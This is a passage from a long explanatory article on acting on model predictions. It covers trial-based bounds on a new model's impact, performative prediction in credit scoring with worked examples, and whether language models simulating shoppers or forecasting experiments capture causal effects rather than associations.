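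According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the American and European medicines regulators calls for monitoring models after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. A regulator monitoring the tumour model's AUC would see it improve. Separate predictions with and without radiotherapy, like those for blood-pressure drugs, would have shown the centre that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours would fall from 40% to 10%. Those predictions would require data on patients who had not received radiotherapy, ideally from a trial.

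Trials of models are expensive and can take years. Balcarcel and colleagues note that changes in patients or medical practice may have made the model out of date by the time the results are reported. If a hospital then retrains the model, the trial will have tested only the old version.

### Bounding a new model's effect from an earlier trial

In July 2026, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, proposed a way to reuse the old trial. Their method does not give a single estimate of how people would fare under the new model. It gives a lower and an upper bound on their average outcome. It requires a trial that recorded the correct answer, or true label, for each person, such as whether a patient really had pneumonia. It also relies on these assumptions:

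- The prediction does not change the true label.
- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than an incorrect one would have.
- People rely more on a model that performs better for the kind of case in front of them. Its correct predictions therefore do at least as much good as the same predictions from a weaker model, and its errors do at least as much harm.
- Some neutral output, such as the absence of an alert, leaves people acting as they would without a model. The method can work without this assumption, but the bounds may be wider.
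- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

To find the lower bound, the researchers work out what the new model would have predicted for each person in the trial, then take the first of these steps that applies:

1. If the new model gives the neutral output, use the average outcome of similar people for whom a tested model, or the group without a model, did the same.
2. If a tested model made the same prediction and the assumption about reliance implies that the new model would do no worse, use the average outcome under the tested model.
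3. If the new model is correct and a tested model was wrong, use the average outcome under the wrong prediction, since a correct one should do at least as well.
4. Otherwise, assume the worst possible outcome.

The lower bound is the average of these values, and the upper bound is derived the same way in the other direction. Step 3 is the main improvement over *Just Trial Once* (2025), an earlier method whose bounds are uninformative when a new model gives an output that the trial never tested on similar cases.

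Zhang and colleagues tried the method in simulations based on an American experiment that gave judges risk scores before bail decisions. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, with credit for defendants who returned to court and a small penalty for requiring bail. In one simulation, the tested model raised an alert for 28% of defendants and the new one for 80%. The new model's true average outcome was 0.726. Their method bounded it between 0.430 and 0.761, while the earlier method's bounds were about 0.70 apart. For a retrained model that raised alerts for 46% of defendants, their bounds were 0.616 and 0.737, and the true value was 0.728.

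An operator can conclude from such bounds that the new model is better only if the old model's average outcome is below the lower bound, which was 0.430 in the first simulation. The method also assumes that judges rely more on more precise models, which was true of the simulated judges but may not be true of real ones.

Trial data can reveal some violations of the assumptions. For example, researchers can look at people for whom one tested model was right and another wrong. If those people did better on average under the wrong model, correct predictions can be harmful and the bounds are not valid. Passing this check does not prove the assumption, because harm to a few people may not show up in an average.

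The method suits diagnosis, because a patient has pneumonia or does not, whatever the model predicts. It would fail for the tumour model if the label were six-month survival. Among every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 30 survive only if they get radiotherapy. If the model predicts that one of these 30 will die, doctors withhold radiotherapy and the patient dies, but if it predicts survival, doctors treat the patient, who then survives. Either prediction would turn out to be correct, including the one that led to the patient's death, so there is no fixed label to compare them with.

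Researchers could instead define the label as whether the patient would survive without radiotherapy, which no prediction can alter. Zhang and colleagues similarly used whether a defendant would miss court if released without bail. In practice, a court observes this only for defendants it releases without bail. When they hid the label for the other simulated defendants, the gap between the bounds in one test grew from 0.14 to 0.20, though the bounds still contained the true value. The cancer centre would be missing far more labels, because it had given radiotherapy to every patient in its original records.

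## Credit scores that change the defaults they predict

In the tumour example, the prediction changed the outcome by changing who got treatment. A lender's prediction can affect whether a borrower defaults by changing the price of the loan. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate to cover its expected losses, and the larger repayments can push the borrower into default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance because saying it is itself an apology.

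### From 5% to 10%

Suppose a bank lends to 10,000 similar people each year. It has always charged them a basic interest rate of 8%, and 5% of them have defaulted. The bank now introduces a credit score p, the predicted probability of default, and adds a risk premium equal to the score. Someone with a score of 5% therefore pays 13%. Each extra point of interest causes some borrowers to default who would otherwise have repaid, so the share who default after receiving a score of p is

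R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p

R is the reaction function, which gives the outcome that follows each possible prediction. The numbers here are invented.

The predictor learns from the old records and gives everyone a score of 5%. At 13% interest, 7.5% of borrowers default. The bank's analysts see that the score was too low, so they retrain the predictor on the new records. It gives the next year's borrowers a score of 7.5%. Those borrowers pay 15.5% interest, and 8.75% of them default.

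| Year | Score | Interest rate | Defaults among 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 750 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 15.5% | 875 |
| 3 | 8.75% | 16.75% | 938 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 17.4% | 969 |
| Eventually | 10% | 18% | 1,000 |

Each round of retraining halves the distance between the score and 10%. At 10% the score is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people react to it, so an auditor would find it perfectly calibrated. But only 500 of these people would default at the basic rate, so the risk premium causes half the defaults.

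Two recent surveys describe a loan like this one in different ways. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, say that the higher rate makes the model underestimate the risk. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The first description fits the initial score of 5%, which was too low, and the second fits the score of 10% after retraining, which the bank's own interest rates made true.

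In the first two years, the bank's staff would probably blame the extra defaults on a worse economy. If a recession had caused them, retraining would be the right response.

### Two ways to misread the 10%

The 10% is the borrowers' risk of default at 18% interest, but an operator may take it to be their risk on any terms. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a score above 8%. It would lend to these borrowers in the first two years and turn them away in the third, when their score reached 8.75%, although 95% of them would repay a loan at the basic rate. The bank would be unlikely to discover its mistake because, as Fybish and Susnjak point out, later training data may include only approved loans.

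The 10% default rate can also be mistaken for evidence of what a lower interest rate would do. Once the score has settled, everyone in this group pays 18%, so the latest records include no similar borrowers who paid less. The records would be identical if interest had no effect and 10% of the group would default whatever they were charged. Cutting the interest rate to 8% would then prevent no defaults, instead of 500.

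Comparing these borrowers with other customers does not reveal how much interest raises default. Suppose the bank also lends to a safer group, 2% of whom would default at the basic rate, and that interest affects them in the same way. Their score settles at 4% and they pay 12%. In the bank's records, 4% of people paying 12% default, as do 10% of people paying 18%. The six extra points of interest seem to raise the default rate by six points, but they actually raise it by three. The bank's pricing rule creates this pattern, because the premium equals the score and the score equals the default rate. Any two groups with accurate scores would show it, even if interest rates had no effect on default.

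The 10% and the 5% are predictions under different interventions. The 10% is the probability of default if the bank assigns a score of 10% and charges accordingly, and the 5% is the baseline risk if it uses no score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses do-notation to distinguish them. It also points out that the framework of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues does not cover the case where nobody deploys a model. Within that framework, the bank could compare one score with another but could not assess the effect of introducing scores.

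### Forecasts that come true after publication

Economists recognised this problem long before anyone trained a credit model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins its history of the problem with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. He argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not produce reliable economic forecasts, because people would act on any forecast that had enough authority, and their actions would change the economy it described.

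In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon with one about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading or the trailing candidate. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

Their answer, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, can be shown on a graph. The horizontal axis is the prediction p, the vertical axis is the outcome R(p), both run from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Because an outcome cannot be less than 0 or more than 1, the curve must be on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and a prediction at that point comes true. For the bank, solving 0.05 + 0.5p = p gives p = 0.10.

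This shows that a correct public prediction exists, but not how a forecaster who doesn't know R could find it. The curve may also meet the diagonal at several points, and the argument doesn't show that any of those outcomes is good.

The argument also fails if the curve jumps, which can happen when an organisation acts on a cut-off. Suppose a different bank offers free debt counselling to borrowers with scores above 15%, and counselling reduces their risk of default from 20% to 10%. No single score is correct for these borrowers, because 10% of them default if they are scored above 15% and 20% default otherwise. If the bank retrained its model every year, its scores would alternate between 20% and 10% forever.

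### Stable and optimal models

The 2020 framework extends these ideas to models that make a separate prediction for each person. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population that results from deploying the model, including people's characteristics and their outcomes. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the population it has helped to create:

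PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's data, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about that person. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the population that results from deploying the first one. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the population that it would itself produce.

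The two can be far apart. Suppose the first bank measures loss by squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 for a borrower who defaults and 0 for one who repays. The average loss after a score of p is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.05 + 0.4p

The stable score of 10% has a performative risk of 0.09. The lowest possible risk is 0.05, at a score of 0%. That score is wrong, because 5% of borrowers would still default, but it removes the risk premium and so halves the number of defaults. Defaults are easier to predict when 5% of borrowers default than when 10% do.

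The bank can check stability by retraining on its latest records and seeing whether the model changes. It can't check optimality this way. If it tested a score of 0% on its current borrowers, 10% of whom default, the average loss would be 0.10, and it would keep the score of 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the current model:

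PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the new model's loss on existing data, which ordinary learning reduces. The difference in brackets is the change in loss from steering people towards new behaviour. For a move from 10% to 0%, the sum is 0.10 + (0.05 − 0.10) = 0.05, so all the improvement comes from steering.

Steering helps borrowers in this case, but the bank would have to use a score it knew was false. Fybish and Susnjak describe a dispute about this kind of choice. One position, which the philosopher Khosrowi calls the appraisal view, is that a model's influence on events can be good. The other, the mitigation view, is that modellers should predict the reaction to their model and correct for it. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the first may let people's values undermine a model's credibility and the second may give up real benefits.

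### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if people's reaction is weak enough. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one population would have to change to become the other. A small ε means a small change in the model can cause only a small change in the population. Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from their best values, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

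With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. For the bank, ε is 0.5, so each round halves the gap between the score and 10%. If each point of interest instead raised default by 1.2 points, the scores would go from 5% to 11%, then 18.2%, then 26.8%, and would keep rising until the bank stopped lending to these people.

Another of the paper's theorems bounds the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. If people barely react, a bank that simply retrains its model will end up close to the optimum. If they react more strongly, the bound may be too loose to be useful. For the bank it equals 1, which rules nothing out because two scores between 0% and 100% can't differ by more than that.

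*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) simulates a more complicated reaction to a lending model, in which rejected applicants replace some of their characteristics with those of other people chosen at random. The researchers retrained the model up to 50 times and averaged the results over 500 runs. The model's performance fluctuated less when they retrained it on data from several past rounds. Using more past data sometimes gave worse results before the model settled, but every version ended up at roughly the same stable model.

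The researchers chose how the applicants would react, so these results are about training methods. Many simulations of lending also leave out the effect of interest rates. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the most common kind of simulation assumes that applicants change their characteristics to get a better score if the benefit outweighs the cost, but that their actual tendency to default stays the same.

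### Accurate scores that do little good

The 1954 papers proved that accurate public predictions exist when people's reaction to them has no jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even when the reaction has jumps. The proof covers cases where predictions change people's outcomes but not the characteristics used to make the predictions, and where each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction. It also allows the predictor to choose predictions partly at random.

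The bank that offers counselling can solve its problem by randomizing. It tosses a coin for each borrower to assign a score of either 15% or 15.01%. Borrowers with a score of 15% get no counselling, and 20% of them default, while those with 15.01% get counselling, and 10% of them default. Overall, 15% default, as predicted, so an auditor who treats the two scores as the same will find nothing wrong.

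The bank doesn't need to know the reaction in advance. One algorithm that Perdomo uses works roughly as follows:

1. When a new borrower arrives, it considers possible scores and looks at its past errors for similar borrowers with similar scores.
2. If scores near a candidate value have been too low, it tries a higher one. If they have been too high, it tries a lower one. It settles where the errors cancel out.
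3. It records the outcome and repeats the process with the next borrower.
4. After n borrowers, it has used n slightly different scoring rules. The final predictor picks one of these at random each time it makes a prediction.

At the counselling bank, scores just below 15% turn out too low and scores just above it turn out too high, so the algorithm stays close to 15%. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of borrowers halves it. The guarantee can also cover many subgroups at once, so the scores are accurate for young borrowers or people with low incomes as well as on average across all borrowers.

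"Efficiently" refers to the number of observations and the amount of computing. A bank may have to wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and the algorithm uses earlier outcomes to choose each new score.

The resulting predictions may also be undesirable. Among 10,000 borrowers, the coin tosses lead to 1,500 defaults, but there would be only 1,000 if everyone got counselling. The bank could achieve that by giving everyone a score of 16%, but the score would be inaccurate because only 10% would default. It would do better to offer everyone counselling regardless of their score. A score of 10% would then be accurate.

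Perdomo gives a more extreme example. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 when the prediction p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when p is higher. The accurate solution is to switch at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it. These predictions are correct in the same sense as the counselling bank's, but they contain no information about who will experience the event. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 gives an average squared error of only 0.01.

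If the event is default, a prediction of 0 leads to a default rate of 1% and a prediction of 1 leads to a default rate of 99%. Both predictions have the same expected squared error. A lender that cares which outcome occurs has to include that preference in its objective, because improving accuracy alone does not favor either one.

Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictors that are accurate in this strong sense are performatively stable. They need not be optimal. This is consistent with the first bank, whose accurate score of 10% was stable but came with twice as many defaults as a score of 0%.

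### Measuring the reaction

Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could account for the effect of interest by making the rate an input to the model. The model would then predict a default risk of 5% at 8% interest, 7.5% at 13% and 10% at 18%. If the score affects borrowers only through the rate, these predictions remain true whichever rate the bank chooses, much as Jane's two predicted risks did not depend on whether she took the drugs.

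The bank might still choose 18%, because even if it loses the whole loan whenever someone defaults, it earns $6.20 for every $100 lent at that rate and $2.60 at the basic rate. But it would know that the higher rate was causing half of the defaults, and a regulator could ask for the same figures.

Adding the rate to the model is useful only if the data include outcomes for similar people charged different rates. Records from a single scoring model do not, because the model gives everyone with the same characteristics the same score. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Lin and Zrnic that avoids this problem. The lender deploys a range of models, uses the results to estimate the distribution map, and finds the model with the lowest estimated performative risk.

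The first bank already has some of the data it needs. A score of 5% led to a default rate of 7.5%, and a score of 7.5% led to a rate of 8.75%. A straight line through these two points has a slope of 0.5 and predicts a default rate of 5% with no premium, which matches the bank's records from before it introduced the score. The bank loses this information if it retrains on the latest year alone.

Lin and Zrnic distinguish two kinds of error in such estimates. One comes from chance variation in a limited sample, and the other from assuming the wrong kind of curve. Data on more borrowers would reduce only the first. The bank has never charged a premium between zero and five points, and the true curve might not be straight there.

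A change in the economy could also mislead the bank. If a recession had raised defaults from 5% to 7.5% and then to 8.75%, the line would be the same even if interest had no effect. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates both kinds of change using 17 credit features, with one part of the data responding to the model and another not.

A trial that assigned interest rates at random during the same period would separate the effect of interest from that of a recession. However, people who accept a loan advertised at 18% may be in more financial trouble than those who accept one at 8%. To avoid this problem, a bank could advertise 18% to everyone and, after people accepted, reduce the rate to 8% for a random half. Everyone would have agreed to pay 18%, so a difference in defaults beyond chance would come from the rate they were charged.

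With 1,000 borrowers in each half and default rates of 10% and 5%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points. If the true difference were one point, the bank would need about 6,600 borrowers in each half just to reduce the margin to one point. A smaller effect would be harder to measure, but ignoring it would also do less damage. In a statistics blog post, *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica (2021) says the 2020 paper does not address when estimating the reaction is worth the effort.

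Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has measured a full distribution map by deploying many models in the real world. Doing so could be expensive or even unethical, and would cover only the models the researchers tried. Most experiments therefore add an invented reaction to real data, as the lending simulations do. A lender with only a rough estimate of the reaction can consider a range of plausible reactions and choose the model that does best in the worst of them. This protects against some mistakes, but only if the true reaction is within the range.

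The framework's generality is another limitation. Kehrenberg and colleagues call it very broad and show that it also covers attempts to fool image classifiers and advice to rejected applicants on how to get a loan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner consider its simplicity a virtue. But D(θ) describes how the population changes after deployment, not why. Defaults might exceed predictions because high interest rates made loans unaffordable, or because applicants had learned to make their finances look better than they were. Lower rates would prevent defaults in the first case. In the second, they would mainly cost the bank money, and it would instead need information that applicants cannot easily manipulate.

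## Language models asked what a price change or policy would do

A lender that has only ever charged one interest rate has no records of what a lower rate would do, so it may be tempted to ask a language model. Language models learn to predict text, and their training text covers so many subjects that they will answer questions about almost any action. Several companies already sell simulated customers, which are language models prompted to react to a product or price as a shopper might. An operator who treats a model's answer as the effect of an action assumes that the model answered the question of what the action would cause, but it may have answered a different question.

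### Simulated shoppers

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) compares simulated shoppers with real ones. In the version revised in November 2025, Gui and Toubia chose 40 supermarket products, such as a pack of Coca-Cola and a dozen eggs, and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price. They asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product at a randomly drawn price. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the same question 50 times for each product and price. Each prompt gave a single price and did not mention that it was part of an experiment. Researchers usually withhold the same information from human participants, a practice called blinding.

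The people bought less as the price rose, but in the model's answers purchases first rose with the price and then fell, forming an inverted U. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which they thought had rarely appeared in the model's training text.

They also asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival brand and a longer shelf life for the product. These details may well be correlated with price in a shop's records, but a price drawn at random today cannot change what someone paid last month. Randomisation balances real customers' pasts across the prices, but a simulated customer has no past until the model supplies one, and the model can supply a different past for each price. That past then confounds the comparison,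 even though the researcher set the price.

The details the model fills in show what it associates with a price, but they do not prove that these associations changed the shape of the demand curve. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the task with GPT-4o and read its written reasoning. GPT-4o's simulated shoppers often assumed a price of zero was a mistake and declined to buy. Similar suspicion might explain some of the low demand at other very low prices.

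### Five dollars on a Tuesday

Suppose a shop charges $3 on weekdays, when 40% of visitors buy, and $5 on busy weekends, when 60% buy. If it raised the weekday price to $5, only 20% of weekday visitors would buy.

| | Buyers among 100 visitors | Takings |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday at $3 | 40 | $120 |
| Weekend at $5 | 60 | $300 |
| Weekday at $5 (never tried) | 20 | $100 |

The shop's records contain only the top two rows, in which the higher price goes with 20 more buyers. At $5, the shop gets 40 more buyers on a weekend day than on a weekday, which hides the loss of 20 buyers caused by the extra $2. An owner who expects $300 from charging $5 on a Tuesday will take in $100, which is less than the shop made at $3.

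Suppose the owner tells a model that the price is $5 and asks whether the customer buys. The correct answer is a 60% chance for a customer who happens to be in the shop when the price is $5, but 20% for a Tuesday customer after the owner has raised the price to $5. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. They prove that no model, however advanced, can then answer both correctly, because any answer that is right for one question is wrong for the other.

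The owner could remove the confusion about the day by adding that it is Tuesday. But the records contain no weekday with a $5 price, so they lack the overlap that adjustment requires. The model would have to get the 20% from something else it had learned.

### Adding detail or describing the experiment

Adding detail to the prompt helps up to a point. Gui and Toubia specified each simulated customer's age, income and household, which improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. They then simulated members of a panel who had taken the same pricing survey and many psychological tests. When the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person, the simulated purchase rates were wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut this error to 9.7 points. But adding further traits, such as attitudes to risk and the environment,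 increased the error again, and it was 19.3 points with 30 facts.

Adding a fact to a prompt can change how simulated customers behave, unlike adjusting for another variable in old records. The model responds to the added fact and may give it far more weight than a shopper would. When Gui and Toubia stated that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and otherwise refused. Many real shoppers would not have noticed the rival's price.

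Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. This reduced the error for every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 53 points to 40, which would still be useless for setting a price. Some of the improvement may have come from two other changes in the prompt. The model was asked to act as an expert predicting a customer's behaviour instead of as the customer, and the price range gave a clue to the regular price.

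Training GPT-4o-mini further on the human answers helped much more. On product types left out of this training, the error was 13 points without a description of the experiment and 11 points with one. Gui and Toubia then mixed in Amazon shopping records, which contain purchases but no refusals. The error rose to 23 points when no prompt described the experiment, but was only 12 when the prompts described it in both training and testing. Labelling the experimental data seems to have helped the model distinguish the two sources.

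Kong and colleagues tested a similar fix on newer models. When they added an introduction explaining that the study varied the price, GPT-4o's demand curve fell steadily, from almost 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. They report that describing the study was also enough for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all from 2025, on this task. But a curve that slopes the right way may be too inaccurate to act on. The shop needs 24% of weekday visitors to buy at $5 just to match its current takings, so a model that predicted 35% would lead it to the wrong choice.

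Realistic answers are also weak evidence that a simulation estimates effects accurately. Gui and Toubia cite a test on 11 experiments in behavioural economics, in which simulations predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the general claim in its title. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) proposes ways to diagnose and adjust for confounding in simulated users. It likewise distinguishes whether simulated people resemble real ones from whether a difference between two simulated conditions is an effect of the treatment.

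### Learning about causes by reading

One reason to ask a language model is that its training text, unlike a shop's records, includes reports of trials in which someone set a price or gave a drug at random and recorded what happened. A model can learn from these reports without having acted itself, just as a medical student can learn from a textbook that a drug works. If someone had published a trial of the thousand patients' treatment, a model trained on the report might have learned the treatment's effect, which no one could determine from the hospital's records.

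A language model's training text includes trial results, but it is also full of ordinary associations, often worded as if they were effects. Both help the model predict the next word, so training favors learning both. The model may therefore have learned the correct effect of an action and still give the observational answer if the prompt resembles a description of everyday life. If nobody has run a trial of anything similar, the text may also contain several possible hidden causes of an association without showing which is real.

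### Forecasting trials before their results appeared

The best evidence that models can predict the effects of actions comes from trials whose results they could not have read. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Vivalt gave the models plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomised. The models forecast the effects without internet access, and Vivalt compared their forecasts with results first released in 2026.

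One question was how much a set of pricing treatments would change a randomly assigned shop visitor's chance of making a purchase, compared with a control group. Questions like this specify the action, the alternative and the people affected, so they leave little room for the ambiguity that Gui and Toubia describe.

Astra's training data ended in April 2026, so Vivalt tested it on 862 effects from 21 papers released from May onwards. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, and its average error was 0.098. If 40% of visitors normally buy, these errors equal about 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points. The table gives the average squared error for the same papers, a measure that gives large errors more weight.

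| Source of the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.040 |

Because most of the effects were small, always predicting zero did fairly well. Astra's error was 39% lower than the better simple rule's. Part of any error comes from chance variation in the trial, which no forecaster could predict. When Vivalt subtracted this chance variation for the effects that had the necessary data, Astra's error was less than half the simple rule's. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

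Some results might have reached the models despite the dates. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures in talks, abstracts and news stories, and asked the models for any results they recalled. The models recalled none from the papers in the study, but did recall some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosures, so this check could detect at least some leaks. Each model still beat the average-effect rule after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones that model had forecast best. Leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the models' success.

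The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Most of Vivalt's 14,103 initial questions could not be matched to a reported number, and only 1,459 entered the main analysis. The trials had unusually detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. A shop owner's one-line question contains much less information. Vivalt also compared the models with simple rules rather than with economists' forecasts of the same trials.

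Astra's typical accuracy would be only just good enough for the shop. If 20% of weekday visitors would buy at $5, the true figure is 4 points below the 24% needed to break even, and an average error could hide that gap. A fall of 20 points is also larger than most effects in Vivalt's sample, so the error could be larger too.

### Earlier tests on surveys and field experiments

In the best-known earlier study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4, a 2023 model, to answer as a representative sample of Americans would after reading each experiment's materials. They took the difference between its simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects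 was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. To check whether GPT-4 was repeating results from its training text, the researchers separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted by its cut-off date, and the correlation remained high. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

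GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this error. Suppose two campaign messages raise support for a policy by 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 4 and 8. The model ranks them correctly, but a campaigner who needs a gain of 6 points to justify the cost would pay for a message that achieves only 4. Halving the predictions would correct this if the model overestimated effects by the same factor on new topics. Vivalt's newer models did not overestimate effects by this much.

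Answering a survey is also different from changing one's behaviour. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions for 276 experiments on real-world behaviour and reports an accuracy of 78%. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from the economics literature, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them, and an accuracy rate does not show how far the predicted effect sizes were from the real ones.

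Training on experimental data may also help here. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved simulated results by training models on responses from past experiments. But in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about real people.

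### Recalling, reasoning and forecasting

A language model that gives the right answer about an action's effect may be repeating a known finding, reasoning from a causal graph it was given, or forecasting the effect of something new. A model that does one of these well may not do the others well.

Models can recall findings, as they did for some of the papers Vivalt excluded. Recall is useful when the finding is correct and applies to the operator's case, but the operator can then look up the original trial and see who took part. Asking the model for the study behind its answer is a reasonable start, as long as someone checks that the study exists. The operator can also describe a famous experiment to the model but alter the treatment or population in a way that should change the effect. If the model still gives the same effect, it is probably repeating the published result.

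To test a model's reasoning, the shop owner could describe a graph in which the day affects both the price and purchases, and the price affects purchases. The owner could then give the model the records for $3 weekdays and $5 weekends and ask what they imply about a $5 weekday. The correct reply is that the records do not determine the answer. A reply of 60% confuses observing a price with setting it. A reply of 20% happens to be true, but the model would be wrong to claim that it derived this figure from the records. If the owner adds that 20% of visitors bought when the shop charged $5 on randomly chosen weekdays, the correct reply becomes 20%. Using an invented product and unusual numbers makes it harder for the model to answer correctly from memory.

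None of the studies above tests this ability directly. The closest evidence comes from a crowdfunding game that Kong and colleagues simulated, in which investors could not see whether an invention was good. In the original experiment, people funded good inventions more often when inventors could choose whether to offer a refund bonus than when the bonuses were random. Given the full rules, GPT-4o produced the opposite result, and describing the two conditions did not help. It matched the human result only after the researchers told it to apply Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. Newer reasoning models often needed less guidance across the study's tasks. But the researchers measured resemblance to people, who may reason badly themselves. They also knew which result they were trying to reproduce, whereas an operator asking about a new policy does not know the result in advance.

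Vivalt's results support the claim that recent models can forecast the effects of new actions, at least for well-described trials of the kind economists run, but they do not show how the models do it. A model could forecast well by matching a trial to similar earlier ones, even if it would fail the test with the graph. Forecasts made this way are enough for an operator whose action has close precedents, but there is little reason to trust them for an unprecedented action.

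The question should describe an intervention, whichever ability the model relies on. The shop owner could write: "On half of next month's Tuesdays, chosen at random, we will charge $5 instead of our usual $3. On the $5 Tuesdays, how many percentage points higher or lower will the share of visitors who buy be?" The owner can then use Gui and Toubia's check by asking the model, at each price, how busy the shop is when it opens and what customers paid last time. These answers should not depend on today's price. The answer for a rival's price next month could reasonably differ, because the rival may respond to the increase, and that response is part of the increase's effect.

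A business that has run its own trials can ask the model to forecast the results of those that finished after the model's training data ended, and check whether its forecasts are more accurate than a prediction of no effect. Asking the same question twice is a weaker check, because a model can repeat a wrong forecast. Vivalt's models gave very similar forecasts when asked twice, which shows only that they were consistent.

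Vivalt suggests focusing research on questions where forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. Suppose a model predicts that between 15% and 35% of the shop's weekday visitors would buy at $5. Revenue from 100 visitors would then be between $75 and $175, compared with $120 now. The shop would learn more by charging $5 on a few randomly chosen Tuesdays than by asking the model again.

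## Whether Scientist AI's causal world model avoids the error

Language models learn causes and associations from the same text, so a user can't be sure which of the two an answer reflects. Scientist AI, the predictor that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to build, would represent causes explicitly. Even so, whether an operator can safely act on its answers depends on how the operator words the question and whether the data are enough to answer it.

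### What the designers claim

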